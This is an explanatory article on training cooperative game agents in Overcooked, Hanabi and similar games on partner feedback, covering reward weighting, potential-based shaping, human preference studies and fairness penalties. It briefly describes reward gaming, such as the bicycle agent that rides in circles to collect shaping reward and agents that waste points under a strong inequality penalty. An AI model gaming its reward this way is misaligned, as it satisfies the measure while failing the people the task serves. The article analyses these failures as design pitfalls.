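# Training cooperative agents on partner feedback instead of task reward

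## What does it mean to train an agent on its partner's opinion?

A cooperative AI agent is a program that works on a task alongside a person, such as one that controls a robot at a shared workbench or a teammate in a game. Researchers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually learns to act in ways that increase the total. The number is normally a task reward, which measures progress on the task, such as dishes delivered or games won. Training on partner feedback makes some or all of the number depend on what the agent's human partner thinks of the collaboration.

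Training an agent on its partner's opinion is worth trying because the partner's satisfaction with the collaboration may not match the team's task score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found that a team's final score only weakly predicted how people rated the AI as a teammate. A partner may also care whether the agent shares the work or gives way now and then, and the usual task reward doesn't measure either.

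### Two cooks in one kitchen

Much of this research uses Overcooked, a simplified version of a commercial video game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the version that most later work follows in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). It remains a standard test. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played it with six kinds of agent and answered questions about each.

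Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Both cooks receive a reward of 20 for each delivery. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with the tile in front, for example to pick up an onion or set one down. The five original kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, the quick method is to pass onions across a counter, but this is not obvious to someone who has started carrying them around it.

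Suppose a person steers one cook and an agent steers the other. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has observed: holding an onion, with the pot two tiles ahead, walk forward with probability 0.9. The reward is the number that arrives after each step, here 20 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. The return is the total over a whole game, or episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

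G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The expected return depends on both cooks' actions, so something has to play the partner during training.

The easiest training partner to obtain is a copy of the agent. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why it works poorly for cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent is safe because the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In the example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the two players share one payoff. An agent that expects a perfect partner heads for the branch worth 8, but if the partner makes a mistake, the pair gets 1, the worst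 possible result.

Agents trained with copies of themselves also settle on habits that other partners may not share. Two cooks who meet can pass each other on either side, but a self-play agent has only ever met partners with its own habit. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call such agents "brittle and stubborn collaborators" in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. One of their participants complained of partners that got "stuck" until the participant moved aside.

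Both groups responded by changing the training partner. Carroll and colleagues used a model that imitates human play, and Strouse and colleagues used a pool of agents at different skill levels. These agents scored better with people. But they were still trained to maximize the task reward, and an agent can coordinate smoothly while leaving the person to fetch plates for the entire game.

### Hanabi

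The other common test is the card game Hanabi. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark because it depends heavily on reading a teammate's intentions. Two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. Three wrong plays end the game, and a perfect score is 25.

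In the card game Hanabi, there are too few hints to describe every card, so good players also consider why a teammate gave a particular hint when they did. Agents that train with copies of themselves can develop a private code for what hints mean. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. Bard and colleagues found that two learning methods averaged more than 20 points in two-player self-play, but only slightly above zero when agents from separate training runs played together.

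### The weighted objective

The simplest way to bring the partner's opinion into training is to add it to the task reward with a weight:

J(π) = E[task return] + λ · E[P]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over many games, P is a term that rises with the partner's satisfaction, and λ is a weight the designer picks. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training.

Suppose policy A delivers 20 dishes per game in the kitchen and its partners rate it 3.0 on a seven-point scale, while policy B delivers 19 and its partners rate it 5.5. At one point per dish, with the rating weighted by λ, A scores 20 + 3.0λ and B scores 19 + 5.5λ, so B scores higher when λ exceeds 0.4.

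| λ | Policy A | Policy B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | A |
| 0.2 | 20.6 | 20.1 | A |
| 0.4 | 21.2 | 21.2 | neither |
| 1 | 23.0 | 24.5 | B |

The weight λ sets how much task reward the designer would give up for one more rating point. At λ = 0.4, that is four-tenths of a dish. The number depends on the units of the reward. With Carroll and colleagues' 20 points per delivery, the same two policies tie at λ = 8 instead of 0.4, so a published weight is hard to interpret without the reward scale. The sum also values a step from 3 to 4 on the rating scale the same as a step from 6 to 7, but people who fill in questionnaires may not use the scale that way.

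A large weight on satisfaction favors odd policies. For example, a policy C that delivers 5 dishes and gets a perfect satisfaction rating of 7.0 ranks above B once λ exceeds about 9.3. The formula doesn't show when giving up dishes for satisfaction stops being sensible. A designer who distrusts any single weight can instead look at the Pareto front, the set of policies for which neither score nor satisfaction can rise without the other falling.

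### Where the partner term comes from

The formula leaves P open, and most of the practical differences between methods lie in how they fill it in.

A designer can write P directly. It might be a penalty on the difference in how many onions the cooks have carried (a fairness term), or a bonus whenever the agent leaves a free pot to its partner (a reward for deference). The game supplies every number the formula needs, so the computer can evaluate it at each training step without asking anyone. The formula's weakness is that it relies on the designer's guess about what partners like.

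Designers can ask people what they like instead of guessing, and use the answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would rate a piece of behaviour. They then train the agent on the model's predictions instead of on ratings from people. Designers often start with a policy that already does the task well and train it further to raise its predicted rating, which is called preference-based fine-tuning. The agent then depends on the model's predictions being right.

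An agent trained on one formula for everyone, or on a model of the average rater, may not suit a particular partner. If one person likes to run the stove and another prefers to handle the dishes, an agent fitted to their average may suit neither. Personalisation makes the agent's behaviour depend on the preferences of one known partner. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, did this in Overcooked with reward terms that the designers wrote and weights that the partner chose. Their agent could earn extra reward for putting an onion in the pot, plating a soup or delivering a dish. Each training episode used new random weights, some of them negative, which the agent could see, so a single policy learned how to behave under many settings. Before a round, a human partner could then set delivering dishes and filling pots to "Encourage", "Neutral" or "Discourage". These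 choices took effect at once, with no further training, but partners could only express preferences about behaviours that the designers had included.

### Why this is not ordinary reward shaping

Adding extra reward to the task reward, as a hint along the way, is an old practice called reward shaping. A beginner agent in Overcooked acts almost at random and rarely completes a delivery, so it has little to learn from. Strouse and colleagues therefore gave their agents 1 extra point for each tomato placed in a soup pot. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an agent that trains on the task reward R plus a shaping reward F, while its designers still judge it by R alone.

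Rewards meant as hints can mislead an agent. Bahrpeyma describes a well-known case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting progress reward on every lap without ever reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping without this flaw. The designer assigns every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent on each move from s to s′ the amount

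F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the bicycle, Φ could be closeness to the goal. Riding towards the goal then earns a reward, riding away brings a penalty, and riding in a full circle brings no net gain. In general, the discounted shaping rewards over two steps add up to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)]. The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, leaving γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀), and the same cancellation happens at every later step. If the potential is zero when the game ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the game started, not on what the agent did. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best (apart from rescaling the original reward). *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014)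 extends both results to games with several players, where shaping of this form preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

The partner terms in this field are meant to change which policy is best. In the kitchen example, the term adds 3.0λ to policy A and 5.5λ to policy B. If it added the same amount to both, training would still pick A and the ratings would make no difference. Because partner terms can change the best policy, Ng and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies. A poorly chosen term can lead to failures like riding in circles, and the task score alone can't show whether the training worked, because the designer may have intended a somewhat lower score.

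### How partners give feedback

A rating scale is the most familiar way to collect a partner's opinion. Siu and colleagues had 241 people play four games of Hanabi with one agent and four with another. After each block, participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with eight statements, such as "I understand the bot's intentions". Each rating covers four whole games, so it is hard to tell which moves led to it. Siu and colleagues therefore also gave participants a button to press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable, which ties the complaint to a single action.

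Comparing two partners requires less of a person than rating each one. In Strouse and colleagues' study, participants reported after every second game which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly. People who use a rating scale differently can still agree on which of two partners was better. However, comparing two bad partners still produces a winner.

Both methods rely on what people report, and participants may report what they think the experimenter hopes to hear. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) also measured what people chose. In one of its studies, 301 people each played a round of a coin-collecting game with an agent and then decided whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Their bonus pay depended on the points they earned. Economists call this kind of choice a revealed preference, as opposed to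 a stated one. It is probably the most credible of these signals and also the least informative, since each participant gave a single yes or no. McDonald and Gonzalez used a similar measure when they let people choose their partner for the last of ten rounds.

Partners also react without being asked. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) treats facial expressions, tone of voice and head gestures as a learning signal. These signals require no effort from the partner and arrive continuously, but they are hard to interpret because a grimace may be a reaction to the agent's move or to the person's own.

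### Why the feedback is scarce

In the studies by Siu, Strouse, McKee and McDonald, people gave their opinions on agents that had already finished training. Using the same kind of answers during training is difficult because agents train for far more steps than people play. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps. Their human participants played 300-step games that lasted a minute, so a billion steps would take about 3.3 million games, or more than six years of non-stop play. Their whole study, in which 114 people played 20 games each, produced about 1,140 preference judgements and roughly 684,000 steps, less than a thousandth of one training run. McDonald and Gonzalez trained for 500 million steps. For Hanabi, Bard and colleagues set a limit of 100 million turns in their category for limited training and ran their most heavily trained agents for 20 billion, whereas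 Siu and colleagues' participants needed between 30 and 90 minutes to play eight games.

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) considers the obvious remedy of replacing millions of games of self-play with millions of games with people, but notes that developers rarely have that kind of access to human players. People also become less willing to give feedback. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), several earlier studies found that human trainers gave plenty of feedback at the start and very little later on. This is a problem for collaboration because the finer points of how an agent treats its partner may only become visible once it can do the task.

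Training a reward model reduces the amount of human feedback an agent needs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as the reward. They instead trained a reward model on people's comparisons and needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task in most of their experiments. The raters compared clips of Atari games and simulated robots that lasted one or two seconds. Clips that short rarely show whether an agent shares the work fairly, and the human partner, who is best placed to judge this, is busy cooking.

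## Do people prefer the partner that scores highest?

If people preferred whichever agent scored highest with them, developers could keep training on task reward and do without scarce human feedback. Experimental results seem mixed. The team's score poorly predicted which partner people liked in Hanabi and in a game about catching moving targets, but people preferred the highest-scoring agent in several cooking games. That agent also outscored the others by a wide margin, which may explain part of the difference.

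### Hanabi ratings and the final score

Siu and colleagues looked for measures of an agent's behaviour that can be calculated without human players and that predict how people will rate the agent. They had every pairing of a large set of Hanabi programs play 125 games, then gave eight of the programs human partners. RandomBot picks legal moves at random. HolmesBot and SmartBot follow handwritten rules, and SmartBot's include common human conventions. The other five learned by reinforcement learning. Three of them, OBL1, OBL2 and OBL4, use off-belief learning, which teaches an agent to rely on what the game has revealed instead of on a private code. The other two, Other-Play and Any-Play, were trained with methods meant to help agents work with unfamiliar partners.

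Participants played with two of these agents, and their first game with each was practice. They gave each agent eight ratings, on qualities such as trust, predictability and mutual understanding, and six of these add up to a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. Participants earned $5 plus a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about the score.

Even so, the correlation between the final score and the teamwork rating was only 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 without RandomBot, which loses almost every game early. At a correlation of 0.20, the score and the rating share about 4% of their variation (0.20 squared). A final score ten points higher went with a teamwork rating about two points higher.

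Two measures from the games between programs had higher correlations. One is action entropy, which describes how varied an agent's moves are:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the agent's turns on which it makes move x, out of 20 possible moves. An agent that discarded on every turn would have an entropy of 0, and one that used all 20 moves equally often would have about 3.0. Without RandomBot, action entropy correlated with the teamwork rating at 0.30. The other measure, instantaneous coordination, is how much one player's move helps to predict the partner's next move. Its correlation with the rating was 0.33, based on a curve that rises and then falls, because Siu and colleagues expected people to dislike both too little and too much coordination. An agent's average score with other kinds of program had almost no correlation with the rating (0.05).

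An earlier paper, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), also found that a higher score did not bring a higher rating. It left open whether people could ever prefer a learned agent to one with handwritten rules. In the 2025 study they did, giving the OBL agents some of the highest ratings.

### Seven agents behind the correlations

The comparison between score and entropy is weaker than it looks. The correlation of 0.20 for score is based on hundreds of different values, because each participant has their own final scores. For measures taken from games between programs, such as action entropy, Siu and colleagues used one average per agent. Everyone who played with SmartBot therefore has the same value for action entropy, and there are only seven values in total when RandomBot is excluded.

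| Agent | Average score with its own copy | Average score with other kinds of program | Action entropy | Instantaneous coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBL1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 0.16 |
| OBL2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 0.27 |
| OBL4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 0.33 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 0.36 |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 0.44 |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 0.45 |

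The three OBL agents have the three highest entropies and the three lowest values for instantaneous coordination. Since people rated these agents highly, almost any trait they share will correlate with the ratings, whether or not people care about it. The significance tests treat hundreds of ratings as separate evidence, but there are only seven agents to compare on entropy. With seven independent points, a correlation between agents' averages has to reach about 0.75 to pass the usual 5% test. The curve for instantaneous coordination also has three adjustable parameters, so it can easily fit seven values.

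Including a single agent, RandomBot, changes the correlation between action entropy and ratings from 0.30 to −0.09, because RandomBot has the highest action entropy (2.91) and the lowest ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that their correlations could help designers choose the weights in a training reward. This would be risky for action entropy, because a large enough weight would push an agent towards random play.

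Noise also weakens the final score's correlation with the rating, because one participant's score depends on the luck of the deal and on that participant's skill. The other measures are averaged over many games, which removes such noise. Between agents, score and rating partly agree. The OBL agents scored higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did, and people rated them higher too, although Other-Play and Any-Play had the best scores with other kinds of program. The Hanabi results therefore give good reason to doubt that scores earned with programs predict what people will like, but they are weaker evidence that people care little about the scores they earn themselves.

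### Moves that look wrong

The same experiment has better evidence on visible mistakes. Some Hanabi moves are plainly bad given the available information, such as discarding a card that hints have already shown to be playable. Agents that did this more often had lower teamwork ratings, with a correlation of −0.20. Siu and colleagues calculate that a one-percentage-point increase in these discards goes with a drop of nine points out of 35. But the seven agents' rates ranged only from about 0% to 0.5% of turns, so the calculation extrapolates to twice the range of the data.

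The button for questionable moves avoids this problem because each click refers to one move. Of the clicks made after the agent played a card, 43% were for a card it had enough information to recognise as unplayable. Of those made after a discard, 13% were for a card it could have recognised as playable. In games between programs, each kind of mistake made up about 1% of turns or less for every agent except RandomBot. The clicks show that people notice these mistakes and object to them, but not how much one mistake lowers the final rating.

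Avoiding such mistakes usually raises the score as well, so here a designer can please the partner without losing points. Good moves that look bad are harder to handle. Siu and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which observers first took for a mistake and later saw as decisive. In a cooperative game, a move like this could damage the partner's trust before its benefit becomes clear. Siu and colleagues propose training the agent not to make such moves, which may lower the score, or telling the partner about them beforehand.

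### When two partners score about the same

The Hanabi agents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what people were reacting to. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided this problem by building five agents from a single planning program and changing a rule or two in each. Their 287 participants played a game in which a person and an agent move around a circular arena and catch moving targets worth up to 15 points each. The person clicks on a target, and the computer steers them to it. Both players' catches count towards a team score, and the screen also shows each player's own score.

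The basic planner considers every sequence of up to three targets and picks the most valuable. The Ignorant agent uses this planner unchanged and ignores which target the person has clicked on. The Omit agent skips that target and any others on the person's path. The remaining three agents add a further rule to Omit.

| Agent | Rule | Share who chose it, up to 5 targets | Share who chose it, up to 15 targets |
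|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Takes the most valuable targets, including the person's | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves the person's targets alone | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stays out of the person's half of the arena | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Also pauses between targets for about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Also goes for the least valuable targets first | 67% | 44% |

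Each participant played a three-minute round with each of two agents, rated both and chose the one they preferred. They then did the same with the other number of targets. The agents had new names and colours the second time, so participants had little reason to think they had played with them before. An agent that people liked as much as the others would have a share of 50%.

The comparison between Ignorant and Omit is the most useful because their team scores were nearly equal. With few targets, Ignorant's teams scored highest and Omit's came close behind. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher than Ignorant's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet among people who played with both, 82% chose Omit when there were few targets and 71% when there were many. Five agents make ten pairs, so each percentage is probably based on about 29 people, but the preference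 is still too strong and consistent to be explained by chance.

The totals were equal, but the games were very different for the person. The Ignorant agent caught the most of any agent, and its human partners caught the least. One participant wrote that a different bot "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

Mayer and colleagues then tested which features of a game predict the choice. Their model gives the odds of choosing agent X over agent Y as a weighted sum of the differences between them:

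log [P(choose X) / P(choose Y)] = β₀ + β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + β₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

X₁ and Y₁ might be the number of "steals", in which the agent caught a target that the person had been going for first. A negative weight β₁ means that people prefer agents that steal less. Mayer and colleagues judged the evidence for each weight using Bayes factors, which compare how well models with and without the feature fit the data. By their convention, a factor above 10 is strong evidence that the feature matters, a factor below one-third is evidence that it doesn't, and a factor from one-third to 3 is weak evidence either way.

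With few targets, steals had by far the strongest effect, with a Bayes factor of about 8,000. With many targets, where players rarely want the same one, the evidence was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 2.5. Score inequality, the gap between the person's points and the agent's, put people off in both conditions, with Bayes factors of 7 and 272. People minded falling behind the agent more than being ahead of it.

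The data don't establish whether the person's score or the agent's drove the choice, though Mayer and colleagues also conclude that neither did. The Bayes factors for the two scores lie between 0.8 and 1.4, too close to 1 to be evidence for or against an effect. Score inequality is calculated from the same two scores, which makes their effects hard to separate in the model. Participants also received $5 whatever they scored, so extra points earned them nothing outside the game.

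Together, the scores, steals and other recorded features predicted 62% of choices correctly, against 50% for guessing. Participants' ratings predicted 84% correctly with few targets and 81% with many. But participants gave their ratings and made their choice within a few minutes of each other, with the ratings for both agents side by side on the screen. Someone who has just rated one agent as more fun to play with is very likely to choose it next. The high accuracy is therefore mainly evidence that people are consistent, and it does little to explain what they liked, though they may well respond to something that the game records miss. The 62% figure is more relevant to a designer who wants to write a reward from quantities the game can supply.

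None of the five agents learned. This makes the experiment clearer, because Omit differs from Ignorant only in how it treats the person's targets. But the experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained with a penalty for steals would behave like Omit. Such an agent might instead avoid the penalty in some unwelcome way, such as staying away from every target near the person.

### Where preference followed score

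The first large result on the other side came from Strouse and colleagues in 2021. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 Overcooked agents by self-play and keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained copy of each. A new agent then learns to play with all 96 copies. They compared this agent with one from ordinary self-play, one from a population that trained together, and one that trained with an imitation of human play.

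The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes with people than each of the other three agents, and people preferred it to each of them. Participants earned ten cents per dish, so they had some reason to want a productive partner. Two later studies reported improvements on this agent. *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (Loo, Gong and Meghjani, 2023) trained an agent that switches between several ways of cooking to suit its partner. It outperformed Fictitious Co-Play with people, who also preferred it. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that 130 participants preferred a new agent to earlier ones. The new agent's reported score advantage comes from games with other programs and with a model of human play, so the study gives only indirect evidence on whether people prefer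 the partner they score highest with.

The clearest numbers come from the most recent experiment, in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). It used a burrito kitchen game in which each cook sees only the area around them. The paper's agent, PIP, learns to estimate where an unseen partner is and what the partner will do next. Sixty-six people each played one two-minute game with PIP and one with each of two earlier agents, GAMMA and GOAT, without knowing which agent was which. They filled in a survey after each game and ranked all three agents at the end.

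| Agent | Average task score | Ranked it first | Overall survey rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476 | 48 of 66 (72.7%) | 5.27 |
| GOAT | 370 | 8 of 66 (12.1%) | 3.18 |
| GAMMA | 356 | 10 of 66 (15.2%) | 3.45 |

PIP had the highest average score, 29% above GOAT's and 34% above GAMMA's, and nearly three-quarters of participants ranked it first. A more direct test would count how many participants preferred the agent with which they themselves had scored highest, which this figure doesn't measure.

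### Does the size of the gap decide?

One possible explanation for all these results is that people prefer the higher-scoring partner when the difference in score is large, but give more weight to other concerns when it is small. Omit and Ignorant scored about the same, and people chose between them on other grounds. In Strouse and colleagues' study, the imitation-trained agent and the population-trained agent didn't differ significantly in deliveries, but people clearly preferred the imitation-trained one (p = 0.003). By contrast, RandomBot ruined the score in Hanabi and came last in the ratings, and PIP won by a wide margin on both score and preference.

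People may also fail to notice small differences. They often play only a game or two with each agent, and luck affects every game. GOAT outscored GAMMA by 15 points, less than the reward for one correct burrito, but people rated GAMMA higher in all six parts of the survey. Yang and colleagues tested only PIP against each of the others, so the small differences between GOAT and GAMMA in score and ratings could both be noise.

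However, a larger score gap doesn't always come with a stronger preference. Strouse and colleagues report t statistics, which divide a difference by its uncertainty. These come from different numbers of games, so comparing them is only a rough guide. Fictitious Co-Play beat the imitation-trained agent easily on deliveries (t = 7.8), but people only just preferred it (t = 2.0). People more clearly preferred the imitation-trained agent to the population-trained one (t = 3.1), although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries. A version of Fictitious Co-Play without the less-trained partners fell furthest behind on deliveries (t = 14.4), yet people's dislike of it was weaker (t = 3.0) than their dislike of the self-play agent (t = 4.9).

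A more serious difficulty is that the agents with the large leads were also more pleasant to work with. The Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more of its time moving than the other agents, probably because it got stuck against its partner less often. It also used the two cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents kept to one. Participants rated PIP's predictability at 4.83 out of 7, against 3.33 for GAMMA and 3.11 for GOAT. An agent that anticipates its partner gets in the way less, which both pleases the partner and leads to more deliveries. People could have preferred these agents because they were pleasant to work with, without caring much about the score. Strouse and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. Participants sometimes preferred other agents to Fictitious Co-Play in two of the five kitchens, and in both of those the cooks work in separate rooms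 and can't block each other.

The hypothesis therefore remains plausible but untested. Testing it would take two agents, one that scores much higher and one that treats its partner better. The closest case so far is the Bottom-Feeder. When there are many targets, going for the lowest-value ones first wastes points, and the agent's popularity fell from 67% to 44%, which suggests that people notice poor play. But 71% of those who also played with the Ignorant agent still chose the Bottom-Feeder over it, accepting a worse strategy to avoid a partner that took their targets. Other qualities can matter too, such as the warmth that McKee and colleagues measured or the control that McDonald and Gonzalez gave people over their partner.

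In Mayer and colleagues' game, an experimenter could slow the Omit agent down so that its team scored 10%, 20% or 30% less than Ignorant's, and find the gap at which people switch to Ignorant. That gap would show how much score people will give up for a considerate partner, which a designer has to guess when choosing the weight λ.

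## How can fairness be written into the reward?

In Mayer and colleagues' arena game, people tended to avoid agents that left them far behind on points. A designer can discourage such gaps by adding a fairness term to the reward. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) explains that fairness concerns how returns are distributed, not how large the total is. The designer therefore has to decide what the partners should share evenly, and several choices are reasonable.

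### Four definitions

Suppose a person and an agent have 12 onions to carry to the pot. The person needs 20 seconds per onion and the agent needs 10. Equal results would mean six onions each, so the person works for 120 seconds and the agent for 60. Equal effort would mean four onions for the person and eight for the agent, so both work for 80 seconds. With a guaranteed minimum share of a quarter, the person carries at least three, and the team can divide the other nine whichever way is quickest. Matching work to ability only makes sense if there is a second job. If there are also plates to wash, and the person washes them as fast as the agent, the person should wash plates while the agent carries onions.

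The usual task reward is the same for all of these divisions. In Overcooked, the cooks get equal rewards even when one does all the work. To use any of these definitions, the designer has to measure something separately for each player, such as onions carried, seconds worked or targets caught.

### Penalising the gap

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a well-known fairness formula from behavioural economics for reinforcement learning. With two players, the agent's reward is

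U = r_own − α · max(r_partner − r_own, 0) − β · max(r_own − r_partner, 0)

The weight α penalises the agent for being behind its partner, and β penalises it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt.

Players rarely score at the same moment, which makes a step-by-step comparison misleading. If the agent delivers a dish and the person delivers one five steps later, there is a gap of one dish both times. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

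eₜ = κeₜ₋₁ + rₜ

κ is below 1. At κ = 0.95, the agent's dish still counts for 0.77 when the person's dish arrives, so the gap is only 0.23.

For an agent with a human partner, β is the more useful weight because it penalizes the agent for being ahead, which is when the person is behind. A large α penalizes the agent for being behind, which gives it a reason to hold the person back. In one of Hughes and colleagues' games, five agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Even one envious agent improved the group's results, but it did so by fining the others for overpicking, and few designers would want an agent to treat a person that way.

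Even a penalty that treats both players alike can go wrong. Suppose the reward is the team score minus β times the gap between the two players' points, and training can reach three outcomes. The person's points come first in each split.

| Person / agent | Team score | Gap | Reward at β = 0.1 | Reward at β = 1 | Reward at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 70 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 60 | −300 |
| 45 / 50 | 95 | 5 | 94.5 | 90 | 45 |
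| 30 / 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The 45/50 split scores higher than 30/70 once β exceeds 1/7. This is what the designer wants, since the person gains 15 points and the team loses only 5. But once β exceeds 7, the 30/30 split scores higher than both. The person is then no better off than under 30/70 and the agent gives up 40 points, which philosophers call levelling down.

The risk begins at a lower weight than the table suggests. If the agent is ahead and wastes one of its own points, the team score and the gap both fall by 1, so the reward changes by β − 1. The agent therefore gains by wasting points when β is above 1, unless it has found a better way to close the gap. Keeping β below 1 removes this incentive.

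The penalty also works badly when players have different abilities. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents on a version of the apple game in which half earned 0.5 points per apple and the other half earned 1.5. With the inequality penalty, the low earners stopped moving.

Demir and colleagues' main remedy is to measure each player's result against that player's own range:

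ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

If a person's results range from 0 to 40 and the agent's from 0 to 100, the 30/70 split becomes a nearly equal 0.75 to 0.70. This scaling, combined with two other changes, led both kinds of agent to cooperate more. It looks useful for human partners, who are often slower than the agent. But each player's range is based on what they have earned so far. If the agent takes most of the targets from the start, the person's maximum stays low, and a person with very few points could appear to be doing well. Demir and colleagues tested the method only in games between programs.

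### Aiming for a target angle

Social value orientation is a concept from psychology that describes how much a person cares about their own results compared with other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward by expressing each split as an angle:

θ = arctan(r_partner / r_own)

The agent has a target angle and loses reward for missing it:

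U = r_own − w · |θ_target − θ|

An agent with a target of 0° aims to keep all the reward, one with 45° aims for an equal split, and one with 90° aims for its partner to have everything. For the agent in the table above, the 30/70 split has an angle of about 23°, 45/50 has 42° and 30/30 has exactly 45°. A 3/3 split also has an angle of 45°, so a large weight w can lead to levelling down here too. Demir and colleagues point out a further problem with negative rewards. The angle is the same when the agent gains 2 and its partner loses 1 as when the agent loses 2 and its partner gains 1, although the first is selfish and the second generous.

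An equal target (45°) produced little cooperation in the 2020 experiments. In a game where someone has to leave the apples to clean a river, groups with this target earned a total of about 1 point, hardly better than the −10 earned by selfish groups. Groups with a target of 90° earned 564 points, but a few agents received most of them.

McKee and colleagues used a different formula in their 2022 study with people:

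U = r_own · cos θ + r_partner · sin θ

At 0°, only the agent's own reward counts. At 45°, both rewards have a weight of about 0.71, so the agent maximises their total. The formula doesn't penalise a gap between the rewards, so the agent would choose the 30/70 split, which scores 70.7, over the more equal 45/50 split, which scores 67.2. The 45° agent in this study is therefore much the same as an agent trained on the team score, and the study compares it with a selfish agent.

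### Warmth and competence in Coins

The study used Coins, a game in which two players, each assigned a colour, walk around a small room and pick up coins of either colour. Any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the partner's colour costs the partner 2. Both players do best if each takes only coins of their own colour, though each always has an incentive to take every coin.

McKee and colleagues trained one agent at 0° and one at 45°. They also made a version of each with a "trembling hand", which replaced half of its moves with random ones. They expected people to see the 45° agents as warmer and the agents without a trembling hand as more competent. After each one-minute game, participants rated their partner on how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent it seemed.

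| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Games with agents | 12, three with each agent | 12, three with each agent | 1, plus a second for those who chose it |
| When participants chose | After every second game | After every second game | Once, after the first game |
| Rewards | As above | 2 points higher for every outcome | 2 points higher for every outcome |
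| What participants chose | Which of their last two partners they preferred | Which of their last two partners they preferred | To play on with the agent or alone |
| Odds ratio for warmth | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| Odds ratio for the participant's score | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Odds ratio for competence | 0.85 | 0.80 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of choosing a partner double when the measure rises by one standard deviation. Studies 2 and 3 used higher rewards so that nobody could lose points, in case people were reacting mainly to losses.

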